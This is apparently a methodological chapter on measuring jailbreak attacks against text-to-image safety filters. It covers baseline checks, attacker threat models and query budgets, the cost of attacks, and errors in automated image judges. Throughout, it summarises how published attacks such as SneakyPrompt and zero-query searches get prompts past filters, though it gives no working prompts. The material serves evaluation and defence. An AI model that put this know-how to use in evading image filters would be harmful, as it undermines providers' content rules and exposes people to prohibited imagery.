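The word list does well partly because Zhang and colleagues built it from the same prompts. They had a language model pick out keywords, then kept the most frequent ones for most subcategories and every name for logos, cartoon characters and political figures. New prompts would probably get past the list more often. It also includes everyday words such as "cash", "store" and "dark", and the name "Alice". A filter that blocked every prompt containing one of them would reject a request for a picture of a grocery store. The table doesn't measure how often harmless prompts would be blocked, because all of its prompts ask for risky content.

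The sexual-content classifier stopped none of the logos, since 73.7% of those prompts succeeded both with and without it. This is a gap in coverage, like the one that let gore past Stable Diffusion's original checker. An attack with a 70% success rate on logos against this filter would look effective, even though the original prompts succeed slightly more often.

### Confirming that the reference prompts are blocked

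A tester measuring an attack should therefore send each reference prompt unchanged and confirm that the system blocks it. The check has to use the same model version, settings and route of access as the attack.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Safety*, found that GPT-5 would draw some kinds of harmful picture in response to a simple request, including general violence, illegal activities, discrimination and offensive gestures. They argue that earlier studies overestimated how well their attacks worked by including such categories. For their test, they took prompts from earlier research, made the descriptions more severe, and limited them to subjects that GPT-5 consistently refused, such as pornography, bloody violence and drug use. GPT-5 refused all 110 resulting prompts when given them directly.

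Two earlier attack methods then succeeded on 1.80% and 3.60% of the prompts, or about two and four of the 110. The paper's own method succeeded on 98.18%, or 108 prompts. The earlier methods added little on prompts that GPT-5 already refused, though they may have worked elsewhere.

Even these low scores may overstate what the two methods added. If each plain prompt had a 2% chance of succeeding, GPT-5 would refuse all 110 in a single round about 11% of the time (0.98¹¹⁰). A second round with the same prompts would produce about two successes on average, as many as the weaker method achieved. The baseline check should therefore allow each plain prompt as many attempts as the attack gets.

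The check also has to cover every system in the comparison. Yu and colleagues ran the attacks on a second model, which they identify as Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the two earlier methods succeeded on 36.63% and 54.95% of the prompts. They conclude that Gemini is less resistant to changes in wording. That may be right, but they had used GPT-5 to check that the plain prompts were refused. If Gemini would have produced images for half of the plain prompts, most of the 54.95% could have succeeded without any attack.

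A study of political images used the same kind of baseline. Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda* reports that the researchers wrote 240 prompts about 36 public figures, such as a request for an elected leader with an extremist symbol. They tested the prompts on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which all used the same image generator. After the researchers rewrote the prompts, up to 86% succeeded on one system, and 68% and 76% on the other two. Ordinary misses by the safety mechanisms can't explain these rates, because none of the prompts had passed in plain English.

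The choice of prompts still affected the results. On one model, prompts built around political symbols succeeded more than 87% of the time, while prompts that described actions or statements succeeded less often. A benchmark with more prompts about actions or statements would have produced a lower overall success rate for the same attack and filters.

A baseline of zero doesn't show that a filter is good, either, because a filter that blocked every prompt about a politician would also score zero. When the researchers added a strict instruction to the system, it stopped every attack, but in some cases it also rejected every harmless political prompt they tried. Testers should therefore pair the reference prompts with harmless ones about the same subjects, such as a president cutting a ribbon, and report how many of those the system blocks.

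The baseline also needs repeating for each new version. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT Images 2.5 produced a safe picture for most political prompts instead of blocking them. OpenAI used different prompts, but if the 240 prompts gave similar results on that version, few would qualify as blocked reference prompts.

### Reporting the plain misses too

Keeping only blocked prompts has an obvious cost, which is that it removes the filter's worst failures from the results. A user who can get a prohibited picture by asking for it doesn't need an attack. In an invented example, two filters each receive 1,000 plain requests for cats, and the generator always draws what the prompt asks for:

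| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests that give a cat | 100 | 800 |
| Plain requests that the filter blocks | 900 | 200 |
| Blocked requests that give a cat after rewriting | 360 (40%) | 40 (20%) |
| Requests that give a cat one way or the other | 460 (46%) | 840 (84%) |

Filter B looks twice as strong if the tester reports results only for the rewritten requests, but it lets through far more cats. Its low rate on those requests may even result from its weakness, because the few requests it blocks are probably the most blatant and may be the hardest to disguise.

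*Beyond Visual Safety* has a related problem, because Yu and colleagues chose their categories by what GPT-5 refused. This in effect derives the content rule from the filter, so H = 1 only where F = 1, and the filter can never count as missing a whole category. OpenAI's policy may well allow some general violence, in which case drawing it isn't a failure. But if the policy prohibits the discriminatory pictures that GPT-5 drew on request, the filter missed them, and the 110 prompts can't reveal those misses.

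The objection is a good reason not to judge a filter by blocked prompts alone, but it doesn't justify dropping the baseline check. Without that check, an attack on Filter B could claim credit for up to 800 cats that the filter would have let through anyway. The tester can avoid both errors by fixing the content rule first, choosing N prompts that plainly ask for prohibited content, and sending them all unchanged. The report should then give these figures for each category:

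- D, the number of plain prompts that deliver a prohibited picture
- K, the number that the system blocks
- S, the number that return only permitted pictures
- A, the number of blocked prompts for which the attack then delivers a prohibited picture

Since a prompt can give different results with different seeds, the tester has to set the number of attempts and the sorting rule in advance. The simplest rule is to count a prompt under D if any attempt delivers a prohibited picture, and under K only if the system blocks every attempt. All other prompts, including those with a mix of blocks and permitted pictures, go under S, so D + K + S = N.

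A/K measures how often the attack works, D/N measures how often the filter misses a plain request, and (D + A)/N gives the share of requests that someone could fulfil by asking plainly, then trying the attack on whatever the system blocked. If the tester also attacks the prompts in S, those successes should be reported separately, because the system hadn't blocked those prompts every time. They may still matter a lot for a product that mostly answers with safe pictures.

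In the political study, K was 240 and D and S were both zero, so A/K and (D + A)/N were equal, at up to 86%. The two ratios differ for Filter A, at 40% and 46% respectively, and for Filter B, at 20% and 84%.

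## Specifying what the attacker knows and may do

An attack's success in turning blocked prompts into prohibited images depends on the attacker as well as the filter. An attacker with a thousand attempts per prompt will usually succeed on more prompts than one with a single attempt, and an attacker who has read the filter's code may need fewer attempts. A threat model states these assumptions in four parts: what the attacker wants (goal), what they know about the system (knowledge), how they can interact with it (access) and how many attempts or other resources they can use (budget).

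The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks by goal, capability and knowledge in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*. One capability is "query access", which means submitting inputs to a model and seeing the outputs. The taxonomy has no separate heading for budget, but it describes reducing the number of queries as the main challenge for attackers without inside knowledge. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a survey mainly of language models, records the query budget separately. This suits image generators too, because every query costs money and may return a different picture.

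### Goal

NIST distinguishes three attacker goals for models that classify or predict: disrupting a service, making the model give wrong answers, and extracting private information. For generative models, it adds a fourth, misuse. Vassilev, a co-author of the taxonomy, describes misuse in a presentation as deliberately getting around the technical restrictions that an owner has placed on a system. Obtaining a picture of a cat from a service that forbids cats is misuse, while making the filter misclassify a prompt is closer to what NIST calls evasion, whatever picture results.

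The attacker's goal determines which definition of success applies. The test should require a semantic match only if the attacker wants a particular scene. If 100 queries return 20 images of a cat, and five of those show it asleep on a cushion, an attacker who wants any cat has succeeded 20 times, while one who wants a cat asleep on a cushion has succeeded five times.

Some goals need other conditions. *TYPO* (2026) studies harmful instructions written inside pictures. A model scores each picture from 0 to 5 for how severe and usable its content is, and an attempt succeeds if the prompt passes and the score reaches a threshold. The attacker looks for the highest-scoring prompt that passes, whereas many real users would presumably stop at the first usable picture and need fewer queries. The attacker in *GenBreak* (2025) wants a varied collection of fluent prompts that produce highly toxic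 pictures. Blocking individual prompts would do little against such a collection, so a defender would have to address what the prompts have in common.

### Knowledge and access

NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing about it, and grey-box if the attacker's knowledge falls in between. Applied to image generators, the three levels are:

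- **Open-box:** the attacker can read the generator and the filter, including their weights and thresholds, and can calculate how a change to the prompt would affect each.
- **Partial:** the attacker has some of this information, such as the type of filter or the identity of the text encoder.
- **Closed-box:** the attacker can only send prompts and see what an ordinary user would see.

An attacker can know how a filter works without having full access to it. Someone who has read the code of Stable Diffusion's checker knows its thresholds, but can't see the pictures it withholds when using a website that runs it. On their own computer, they could switch the checker off. Testing an open model's filter is therefore informative about services that deploy the filter, but not about what someone could generate on their own computer.

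The label "black-box" also covers quite different situations. The black-box attacker in *GenBreak* has to prepare prompts on another model and, unlike the grey-box attacker, doesn't see generated pictures that the filter blocks. The black-box attacker in *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) can query the target throughout the search.

| Attacker | Can query the target while searching? | What a block reveals |
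|---|---|---|
| Open-box | Yes | Everything, including the filter's internal scores |
| *GenBreak*, grey-box | Yes | The verdict and the withheld picture |
| *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks*, *TYPO* | Yes | The verdict only |
| *GenBreak*, black-box | No | Nothing that can guide the search |

The difference between the second and third rows matters for image checkers. An attacker who sees a withheld picture of a cat knows that the generator produced the cat and that only the checker blocked the picture. The attacker can't learn this from a refusal alone.

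For attacks on classifiers, NIST distinguishes attackers who receive the model's confidence scores from those who receive only its final decision. A closed-box attacker on an image service is between the two, because the filter gives only a yes or no, but the attacker can measure how close any returned image is to the goal. The metaphor paper gives its attacker a separate image-text matching model for this purpose.

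An attacker's knowledge of the defence can also change a result. Yang and colleagues added a filter that rejects non-English words to Stable Diffusion's own checker. They restricted their search to English words and still got every prompt past both filters at least once. TextBugger, an older attack that they didn't adapt in this way, fell from 100% to 36.38%. A developer who had tested the new filter only against TextBugger would have greatly overestimated it. NIST warns that researchers have often published defences that were tested against weak attackers and then broken by stronger attacks. It therefore recommends adaptive attacks, in which the attacker takes the defence into account.

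### SneakyPrompt's threat model

The attacker in Yang and colleagues' *SneakyPrompt* has closed-box access to an online image generator. They can make only a limited number of queries, because many services charge for each one. They can see when the service blocks a prompt, for instance because it returns a black image, but they can't see the prompt's embedding or anything else inside the model. They can also run a text encoder on their own computer without limit.

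This local encoder may or may not be the same as the target's. Stable Diffusion's encoder is public, so an attacker can download an exact copy. DALL·E 2's was not, so the attacker had to use a similar one and hope that the results would carry over. Yang and colleagues tested both cases against Stable Diffusion's checker:

| | Different encoder | Same encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that passed during the search | 100% | 100% |
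| Passes when re-used | 69.35% | 68.87% |
| Average queries to the service | 9.51 | 9.60 |
| FID from the unfiltered pictures (lower is closer) | 108.31 | 97.25 |

An exact copy of the encoder brought the pictures closer to the intended ones but hardly affected how often prompts passed the checker. Keeping the encoder secret would therefore have given this checker little protection. The result might differ for a stronger filter, since both versions had already reached 100% against this one.

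The limit on queries matters more. Yang and colleagues allowed their main method 60 queries per reference prompt and three simpler search methods 5,000. One of the simpler methods chose replacement words at random. It also got every prompt past the checker, but needed 1,094 queries on average, about 115 times as many as the main method. The two would look equal in a table showing only pass rates. With a limit of 60 queries, the random search would probably have failed on nearly every prompt.

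Only queries to the online service count towards the limit. A variant of the attack that used the local encoder more averaged 2.18 queries instead of 9.51, and 96.42% of its prompts passed. Query limits therefore slow attackers less if they can move the search to their own computers.

### One-time and re-used prompts

Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways of using the results. In a one-time attack, the attacker searches for a new prompt whenever they want a picture. In a re-use attack, they take a prompt that has already worked for them or somebody else. The paper treats re-use as the default because it avoids a new search.

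The two rates have different denominators. The one-time rate covers all the prompts that the search produced, while the re-use rate covers only those that passed the first time. This can reverse the order of the filters:

| Filter | One-time pass rate | Re-use pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 100% | 69.35% |
| A text classifier | 78.84% | 100% |
| DALL·E 2's own filter | 57.15% | 100% |

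DALL·E 2's filter looks the strongest of the three against an attacker who searches for prompts from scratch, but Stable Diffusion's checker looks the strongest against one who has a list of prompts that worked before, because each new seed produces a new picture that the checker may block. Both bypass rates are correct, but a report that gives only one of them covers only one kind of attacker.

Searching for prompts and copying them also call for different defences. Limiting queries or suspending accounts after repeated blocks makes searching harder, but does little against someone who copies a prompt from a forum and succeeds on the first try. Developers can counter copying by collecting shared prompts and updating the filter to catch them, though attackers can still search for new ones.

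### An attacker who searches without querying the target

In *Mind the Gap*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) assume an attacker who searches for prompts using publicly available models as stand-ins for the target service, and contacts the service only after the search is finished. "Zero-query" therefore describes only the search, since obtaining a picture still takes at least one query.

They tested 150 prompts on six combinations of two prompt filters and three open generators. With four pictures per prompt, an average of 29.2% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture according to one automated judge, and 33.3% according to another. On OpenAI's GPT-image-2, the figures were 26.67% and 40.00%. That test used a smaller sample. It was probably 45 prompts, because all the reported percentages are multiples of 1/45, in which case 26.67% is 12 prompts.

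Monitoring for repeated failures can't detect this attacker's search, because the provider receives nothing until the prompts are finished. The filter therefore has to catch a prompt the first time it is submitted. The six combinations had no image checker, so the averages don't show how many of the pictures one would have caught after generation.

Knowing the type of filter helped this attacker. When Li and colleagues prepared prompts against a stand-in for only one type, a text classifier, 80% passed the target filter of that type, but only 10.67% passed the other target filter, which was based on a language model. When they prepared prompts against both types, 75.33% passed the text classifier and 49.33% passed the other filter. A provider that discloses which type of filter it uses may therefore help attackers. This is a drawback of the open documentation that Rando and colleagues recommend,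 although secrecy helps less against attackers who prepare for several types.

Li and colleagues also compared their attack with *SneakyPrompt*, but under a different threat model from *SneakyPrompt*'s own. They let *SneakyPrompt* query Stable Diffusion v1.5 with its original checker up to 60 times, then sent the resulting prompts to the six targets. On one target that used the same generator with a text classifier, *SneakyPrompt* succeeded on 17.33% of prompts and the new attack on 50.00%, according to the first judge.

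Li and colleagues say that *SneakyPrompt*, the older attack, had an advantage because it could query the same generator. That was an advantage, but *SneakyPrompt* could no longer query the filter it had to pass, and it was designed to use that filter's feedback. The comparison is fair for an attacker who can't query the target, but it doesn't show which attack would do better if both could query it.

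### An attacker with ordinary language and no tools

*Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who writes prompts in ordinary language, with no access to the model's internals and no automated search. It tests five general strategies and reports success rates of up to 74.47%.

That maximum comes from the best strategy on an open version of Stable Diffusion, with four pictures per prompt and one of three automated judges. With one picture per prompt, the same strategy and judge gave 54.95%. Mustafa and colleagues also tested Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen, making 150 attempts with each strategy on each system. The best strategy succeeded in 69.33% to 74.00% of attempts, and no strategy fell below 49.33% on any of these systems. The results tables include no success rate for plain requests, so it isn't clear how much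 the rewording raised these rates.

The 74.47% cannot be compared directly with the 33.3% in *Mind the Gap* because the two papers used different prompts and filters. The low-effort paper still matters to defenders because it widens the range of possible attackers to anyone with an account. Detecting gibberish or automated traffic won't stop them, so the safeguards have to recognise the request in an ordinary sentence or the content of the finished picture. However, Mustafa and colleagues are researchers who know how filters work, and a casual user with the same freedom might do less well.

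Evidence from outside image generation suggests that real attackers often use simple methods. NIST cites a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords). Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple tricks such as cropping and blurring rather than optimisation algorithms. The sample excluded pages that had fooled the detector completely, so the study doesn't rule out more sophisticated attacks.

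### Costs and limits that papers leave out

An attacker who is allowed 1,000 queries in a test may find it hard to make that many on a commercial service. *Fair ASR* (2026) argues that comparisons of attacks should use calls to the target model as the common budget, partly because every attack has to make them and a tester can count them. It also points out that providers impose quotas and rate limits, and may warn or suspend users who repeatedly send adversarial queries. Attack papers often give a maximum number of queries without saying how a provider would respond to them.

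If a service charges $0.04 per query and suspends an account after 50 blocked prompts, an attack that needs 25 queries to produce a picture costs $1 per picture, and an account lasts for at least two pictures. An attack that needs 1,000 queries, nearly all of them blocked, costs $40 per picture and uses up about 20 accounts. Whether the second attack is realistic depends on how easily the attacker can open new accounts, so the number of queries alone isn't enough to judge it. A tester should also check whether the service charges for blocked prompts.

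Refusals can differ in how much they reveal. If the service says that the prompt broke its rules, the attacker knows that the prompt filter blocked it. If the service says that it withheld the picture, the attacker knows that the prompt passed the filter but the image checker blocked the result. Using the same message for both cases would reveal less to attackers, but it would also make it harder for users to understand why a harmless request was blocked. *SneakyPrompt* treats a black image and a missing image alike, so its search doesn't use this information even when the service provides it.

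Filter updates during a test can also distort the result. If an attack succeeds on 40% of prompts before an update and 10% after it, the average of 25% describes neither version. Testers can look for such changes by sending the same small set of prompts at the start, middle and end of the test. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which concerns attempts to copy language models by collecting their answers, ties each threat model to one provider's interface at one point in time, a restriction that also makes sense for image services.

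### How the budget can change the ranking

A larger budget doesn't help every attack equally. Ying and colleagues found that the success rate of their attack, which puts harmful text into pictures, rose on Qwen-Image from 59% with no rounds of feedback to 71% with two. Further rounds added little. An attack that starts with a lower success rate but keeps improving could overtake it when more rounds are allowed.

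In an invented example, Attack A prepares one prompt in advance for each request. The prompt is good enough for 40% of requests, and in those cases each query has a 50% chance of returning the prohibited picture. Attack B tries a new wording with every query. It can eventually succeed on 80% of requests, but each query has only a 1% chance. With a budget of N queries per request, the success rates are:

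A(N) = 0.4 × (1 − 0.5ᴺ)

B(N) = 0.8 × (1 − 0.99ᴺ)

| Queries allowed per request | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 40.0% | 7.6% |
| 69 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 100 | 40.0% | 50.7% |
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 80.0% |

With 10 queries, Attack A is about five times as successful as Attack B, but with 1,000 queries, Attack B is twice as successful as Attack A. A paper that reported results for only one of these budgets could truthfully call either attack better, depending on the budget.

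The costs differ far more than the success rates. Suppose each attack stops when it succeeds or reaches its query limit. For 100 requests, Attack A, with a limit of 10 queries per request, makes about 680 queries and gets 40 pictures. Attack B, with a limit of 1,000, makes about 28,000 queries and gets 80 pictures, and 20,000 of its queries go to the 20 requests that never succeed. At $0.04 per query, each picture costs $0.68 with Attack A and $14 with Attack B. If every failed query counts as a block and the service suspends accounts after 50 blocks, Attack A uses up about 13 accounts and Attack B about 560.

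Attack A may therefore be the greater threat to a provider that suspends accounts effectively, while a provider that lets anyone open new accounts freely should worry about both. Plotting the success rate against the number of queries would show where one attack overtakes the other, which a single percentage can't show.

### A threat-model statement to fill in

The examples describe an invented test of a service that forbids pictures of dogs and cats.

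| Part | Statement to complete | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The attacker wants … and needs … successes per request. | Any picture of a cat, in any scene; one |
| Semantic match | The picture must / need not match the reference prompt, because … | Need not, because any cat will do |
| Knowledge | The attacker knows … about the generator, the filters and the content rule. | The published content rule, but not the filters or the text encoder |
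| Access | The attacker uses … and can change … | The public API; the prompt, but not the seed or the safety settings |
| Feedback | After a block, the attacker learns … | That the service refused, but not which filter objected |
| Own resources | Outside the service, the attacker has … | One computer and public models, with no limit on their use |
| Budget | For each request, the attacker may send … queries, including / excluding blocked ones, at … per query. | 60, including blocked ones, at $0.04 |
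| Use of prompts | The attacker searches for new prompts / re-uses prompts from …, and tries each finished prompt … times. | Searches for new prompts; ten times each, with new seeds |
| Provider's response | The service limits queries to … and suspends accounts after … | 100 an hour; 50 blocked prompts |
| Version and dates | The test covers version … from … to …, with checks for filter changes on … | Version 2.1, 1 to 14 October 2026; 1, 7 and 14 October |

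## Judging the returned image

An attacker with 60 queries for each of 100 requests can collect thousands of pictures, and the evaluator has to decide which count as successes. A picture counts if the content rule prohibits it and, when the attacker wants a particular scene, it also shows that scene. If the rule prohibits cats, a picture of a cat in the wrong scene meets only the first condition.

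Each judgement has its own errors. If a judge recognises 90% of prohibited pictures and 90% of matching ones, and the errors are independent, it recognises both properties in only 81% of the pictures that have them.

### What the usual judges detect

Three small classifiers appear in many evaluations. NudeNet detects exposed body parts and gives each a label and a confidence score. Q16 compares a picture's CLIP vector with two learned vectors, one for morally positive pictures and one for morally negative ones. The multi-headed safety classifier (MHSC) also starts from the CLIP vector, but has a separate small classifier for each category of harm.

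In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) used the classifiers' documentation and training data to work out which of 11 categories each one covers. NudeNet covers only sexual content. Q16 covers nine categories, including violence, hate and self-harm, but not sexual content. MHSC covers sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political pictures. An evaluator who runs NudeNet alone on violent pictures will therefore measure a success rate near zero.

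Evaluators often count an image as unsafe if either NudeNet or Q16 flags it, as *SHIFT* (2026) does. Like adding a second filter to a product, this reduces misses but increases false alarms.

Multimodal language models are more flexible because the evaluator can give them the content rule in words. *SafeVision* (2025) supplies its written policy to GPT-4o and several other models. *GEM* (2026) asks Gemini yes-or-no questions about things that have no standard classifier, such as the cartoon character Pikachu. But in UnsafeBench, GPT-4V did clearly worse when the prompt only asked whether a picture was safe than when it defined the prohibited content.

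Researchers usually measure the other judges against human raters. Some studies also use human raters to check results from automatic classifiers. For *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), five students labelled 20,000 pictures as nude or not nude.

### Accuracy by category

Qu and colleagues collected 12,932 pictures from the web and from a gallery of AI images, and three of them labelled the pictures by hand. They scored each judge by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged pictures that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe pictures that the judge flags):

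F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect judge scores 1. A dash in the table means that the judge doesn't cover the category.

| Category | NudeNet | Q16 | MHSC | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.624 | – | 0.757 | 0.847 |
| Shocking | – | 0.784 | 0.749 | 0.839 |
| Violence | – | 0.648 | 0.426 | 0.738 |
| Harassment | – | 0.475 | – | 0.681 |
| Self-harm | – | 0.483 | – | 0.590 |
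| Hate | – | 0.533 | 0.292 | 0.423 |

F1 doesn't show whether a classifier tends to miss unsafe pictures or wrongly flag safe ones. For hate, Q16 missed 30.6% of the unsafe pictures and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the safe ones, while GPT-4V missed 14.4% and wrongly flagged 42.5%. An evaluator who switched from Q16 to GPT-4V would probably report much more hateful content from the same generator.

The type of picture also affects how well a detector performs. On sexual content, NudeNet scored 0.650 for real-world images and 0.596 for AI-generated ones, while MHSC scored 0.692 and 0.815. Training data probably explains much of the difference, since NudeNet was trained on real photographs and MHSC on generated pictures. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports that a nudity detector missed 11.94% of clear cases in generated pictures and more than 20% in two other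 collections.

These scores leave out 2,786 pictures, about 22% of the total, that the labellers couldn't call safe or unsafe, for example because they were too blurry. A tester can't drop such pictures so easily, because each one used up a query. The labellers also disagreed fairly often, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Newer models seem to be weak in the same categories. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small multimodal model, with the majority verdict of human volunteers on 328 pictures. The labels were safe, partial violation, full violation and not relevant. With safe and partial violation merged, the model agreed with the volunteers on 93.0% of sexual pictures and 90.0% of violent ones, but only 78.6% for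 hate and 70.0% for harassment. Each category had only about 40 pictures, so these percentages are rough.

The model found 32 of the 34 pictures that volunteers called full violations, a recall of 94.1%. But it gave that label to 85 pictures, so 53 were false alarms. A tester who relied on the model would have reported a violation rate of 25.9%, compared with the volunteers' 10.4%.

### Lenient judges and harmless pictures

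The same judge can also apply quite different rules depending on its settings. NudeNet has labels for exposed armpits, bellies and feet, and some papers count all of these as nudity. *ScaleErasure* (2026) lists 1,042 NudeNet detections for an unmodified generator. Of these, 485 were armpits, 195 were bellies and 31 were feet, or 68% in total.

The choice of which detections to count can change which system looks safer. In the same table, a model edited with an erasure method called UCE has 646 detections on the broad list, 38% fewer than the unmodified generator. On the narrow list, which counts only buttocks, female breasts, genitals and anuses, UCE does worse than no safeguard, with 345 detections against 303 for the unmodified generator.

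NudeNet's confidence threshold also varies between papers. It is 0.50 in *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026), 0.60 in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* and 0.80 in the comparison by Kil and colleagues, who raised it to reduce false alarms. *VisualErase* (2026) reports that male torsos, suits of armour, puppets and blur resembling censorship can trigger NudeNet. The paper's own rule, which requires recognisable explicit anatomy, produced no false alarms on 83 labelled pictures but missed 4 of the 19 explicit ones.

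Changing the judge can reverse a ranking even when the pictures stay the same. Kil and colleagues scored the same pictures from one set of 1,000 nudity prompts with Qwen3-VL-8B and with NudeNet:

| Safeguard | Full violations (Qwen3-VL-8B) | Flagged (NudeNet) |
|---|---|---|
| EBSG, the paper's own method | 15.4% | 42.5% |
| SAFREE with SGF, an earlier combination | 18.6% | 12.5% |

EBSG does slightly better under the judge its developers chose but much worse under NudeNet. The human comparison supports using Qwen3-VL-8B, but Kil and colleagues acknowledge that a difference in rankings doesn't show which judge judged a particular image correctly.

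In an even more extreme example from chatbot research, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that one type of attack had an average success rate of 96.0% under keyword matching but 2.7% when a language model scored the answers.

### When the judge resembles the filter

The opposite error, missing successful bypasses, is hard to avoid if the judge and the image checker are the same classifier. The user receives only pictures that the checker has allowed, so the judge will allow them too. The measured success rate is then zero, even if cats are prohibited and every delivered picture shows one.

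Two different classifiers can have a milder form of this problem if they rely on the same features or similar training data. Suppose a generator draws 100 cats, the checker misses 20 of them, which reach the user, and the judge misses 10% of cats overall. If the two classifiers' errors are independent, the judge finds 18 of those 20 cats. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 8 of the 100, so the judge finds only 12 of the 20. An evaluator who relied on the judge's 90% sensitivity to cats in general would not notice that its sensitivity is only 60% on the cats that reach the user.

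Q16, MHSC and Stable Diffusion's own checker all use CLIP, so their errors probably overlap. *HTS-Attack* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tested several attacks on Stable Diffusion's checker and judged the results with both Q16 and MHSC. Both judges may have undercounted successes because of this overlap, but they still disagreed on whether an attack called QF-PGD did better than prompts from the I2P dataset. The I2P prompts, with four pictures each, succeeded 32.5% of the time under Q16 and 27.5% under MHSC, while QF-PGD succeeded 39.0% of the time under Q16 and 16.5% under MHSC.

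*From Seed to Harvest* (2025) used Stable Diffusion's checker as a judge alongside Q16 and NudeNet. For one set of prompts, Q16 gave a rate of 12.48% and the checker gave 1.52%. Part of this gap probably exists because the checker covers only sexual content. If the checker had also been used to filter the images, its rate would have been zero.

A judge that guides the attacker's search can instead cause overcounting, because a search that continues until the judge flags a picture can end on a false alarm. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless pictures and these errors are independent, a search that produces 14 harmless pictures has a 51% chance of at least one false success (1 − 0.95¹⁴).

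### One attack under two detectors

In *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026, not the *SneakyPrompt* group) checked whether their attack's success rates depended on the detector. They used 95 prompts for sexual content and counted an attack as successful if NudeNet flagged the picture. They then rescored some of the results with a detector from Falconsai that the attack hadn't used.

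| Safeguard | NudeNet | Falconsai | Change in successful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 93.68% | 84.21% | −9 |
| Text classifier | 80.00% | 86.32% | +6 |
| Image classifier | 100% | 84.21% | −15 |
| CLIP-based image classifier | 98.95% | 84.21% | −14 |
| Safety guidance (SLD) | 55.79% | 58.95% | +3 |
| Concept erasure (ESD) | 36.84% | 38.95% | +2 |

The paper concludes that the trends are consistent across detectors, which is true of the broad pattern. Under both detectors, the attack succeeds much more often against the four filters than against safety guidance or erasure, and least often against erasure.

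The ranking of the four filters depends on the detector. The text classifier is the strongest filter under NudeNet, with 13 fewer successful prompts than the word list, but the weakest under Falconsai, though by only two prompts. The success rates for the four filters span 20 percentage points under NudeNet and about two under Falconsai, so only NudeNet would give a developer a clear basis for choosing between them.

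The paper gives only totals, which can also hide disagreements about individual prompts. For the text classifier, the net gain of six could mean that six prompts became successes, or that ten became successes and four became failures.

Some of the drop for the image classifiers may come from the way the attack searched for prompts. The paper names NudeNet as an example of the classifier that guided the search, and NudeNet was also used to compute the final score. The search method can't explain why the rate for the text classifier rose. Falconsai may have flagged pictures that NudeNet missed, or harmless ones.

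The paper also reports that two people checked 100 samples, with a kappa above 0.82. It describes agreement between people and the automated judge as high, but doesn't give false alarm or miss rates for either detector. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues raised NudeNet's threshold to 0.4 in another check, success on the generator SDXL fell from 97.89% to 78.95%, or by 18 prompts. The new threshold was stricter than their original one but still below the 0.6 used in several other papers. The attack clearly works often, but its exact success rate depends heavily on the detector and threshold.

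### Correcting for judge error

An evaluator who knows how often a judge makes each type of error can correct the measured rate with simple algebra. Suppose 5% of the pictures are prohibited, and the judge flags 90% of prohibited pictures (its sensitivity) and 5% of harmless ones (its false positive rate). Among 1,000 pictures, it flags on average 45 of the 50 prohibited ones and 47.5 of the 950 harmless ones. The measured rate is therefore 9.25%, nearly double the true rate, and more than half of the flagged pictures are harmless.

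With r as the true rate, s as the sensitivity and f as the false positive rate:

measured rate = s · r + f · (1 − r)

Solving for r gives:

r = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

Here the formula gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05, the true rate. It is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator (1978). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses it for language models that act as judges.

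The correction matters most when violations are rare. If 5% of a set of pictures were hateful and the error rates from UnsafeBench applied, Q16 would flag about 19% of the set and GPT-4V about 45%. With the right error rates, the formula would correct both figures to 5%.

The formula can also give a negative answer, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. If the judge in the example had flagged 4% of the pictures, less than its false positive rate, the corrected rate would be −1.2%. Replacing negative answers with zero makes the average estimate too high. In simulations for *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), this happened when the true rate was at most 5% and the false positive rate was at least 5%. The example is right at that limit.

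The error rates are estimates too. If a test on 100 harmless pictures produces five false alarms, the false positive rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%. With a measured rate of 9.25%, the corrected rate would range from below zero to 8.2%. Fifty false alarms among 1,000 harmless pictures would narrow that range to about 3.3% to 6.3%, ignoring other sources of uncertainty.

The correction magnifies measurement error more when the judge is poor. With a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 50%, the denominator, s − f, is 0.1, so a one-percentage-point error in the measured rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the same instability. If the judge doesn't cover a category, s and f may be equal, and the formula divides by zero.

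According to *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated judges for customer transactions, a measured rate of zero from a judge with low sensitivity can't establish a limit on the true rate without separate human data.

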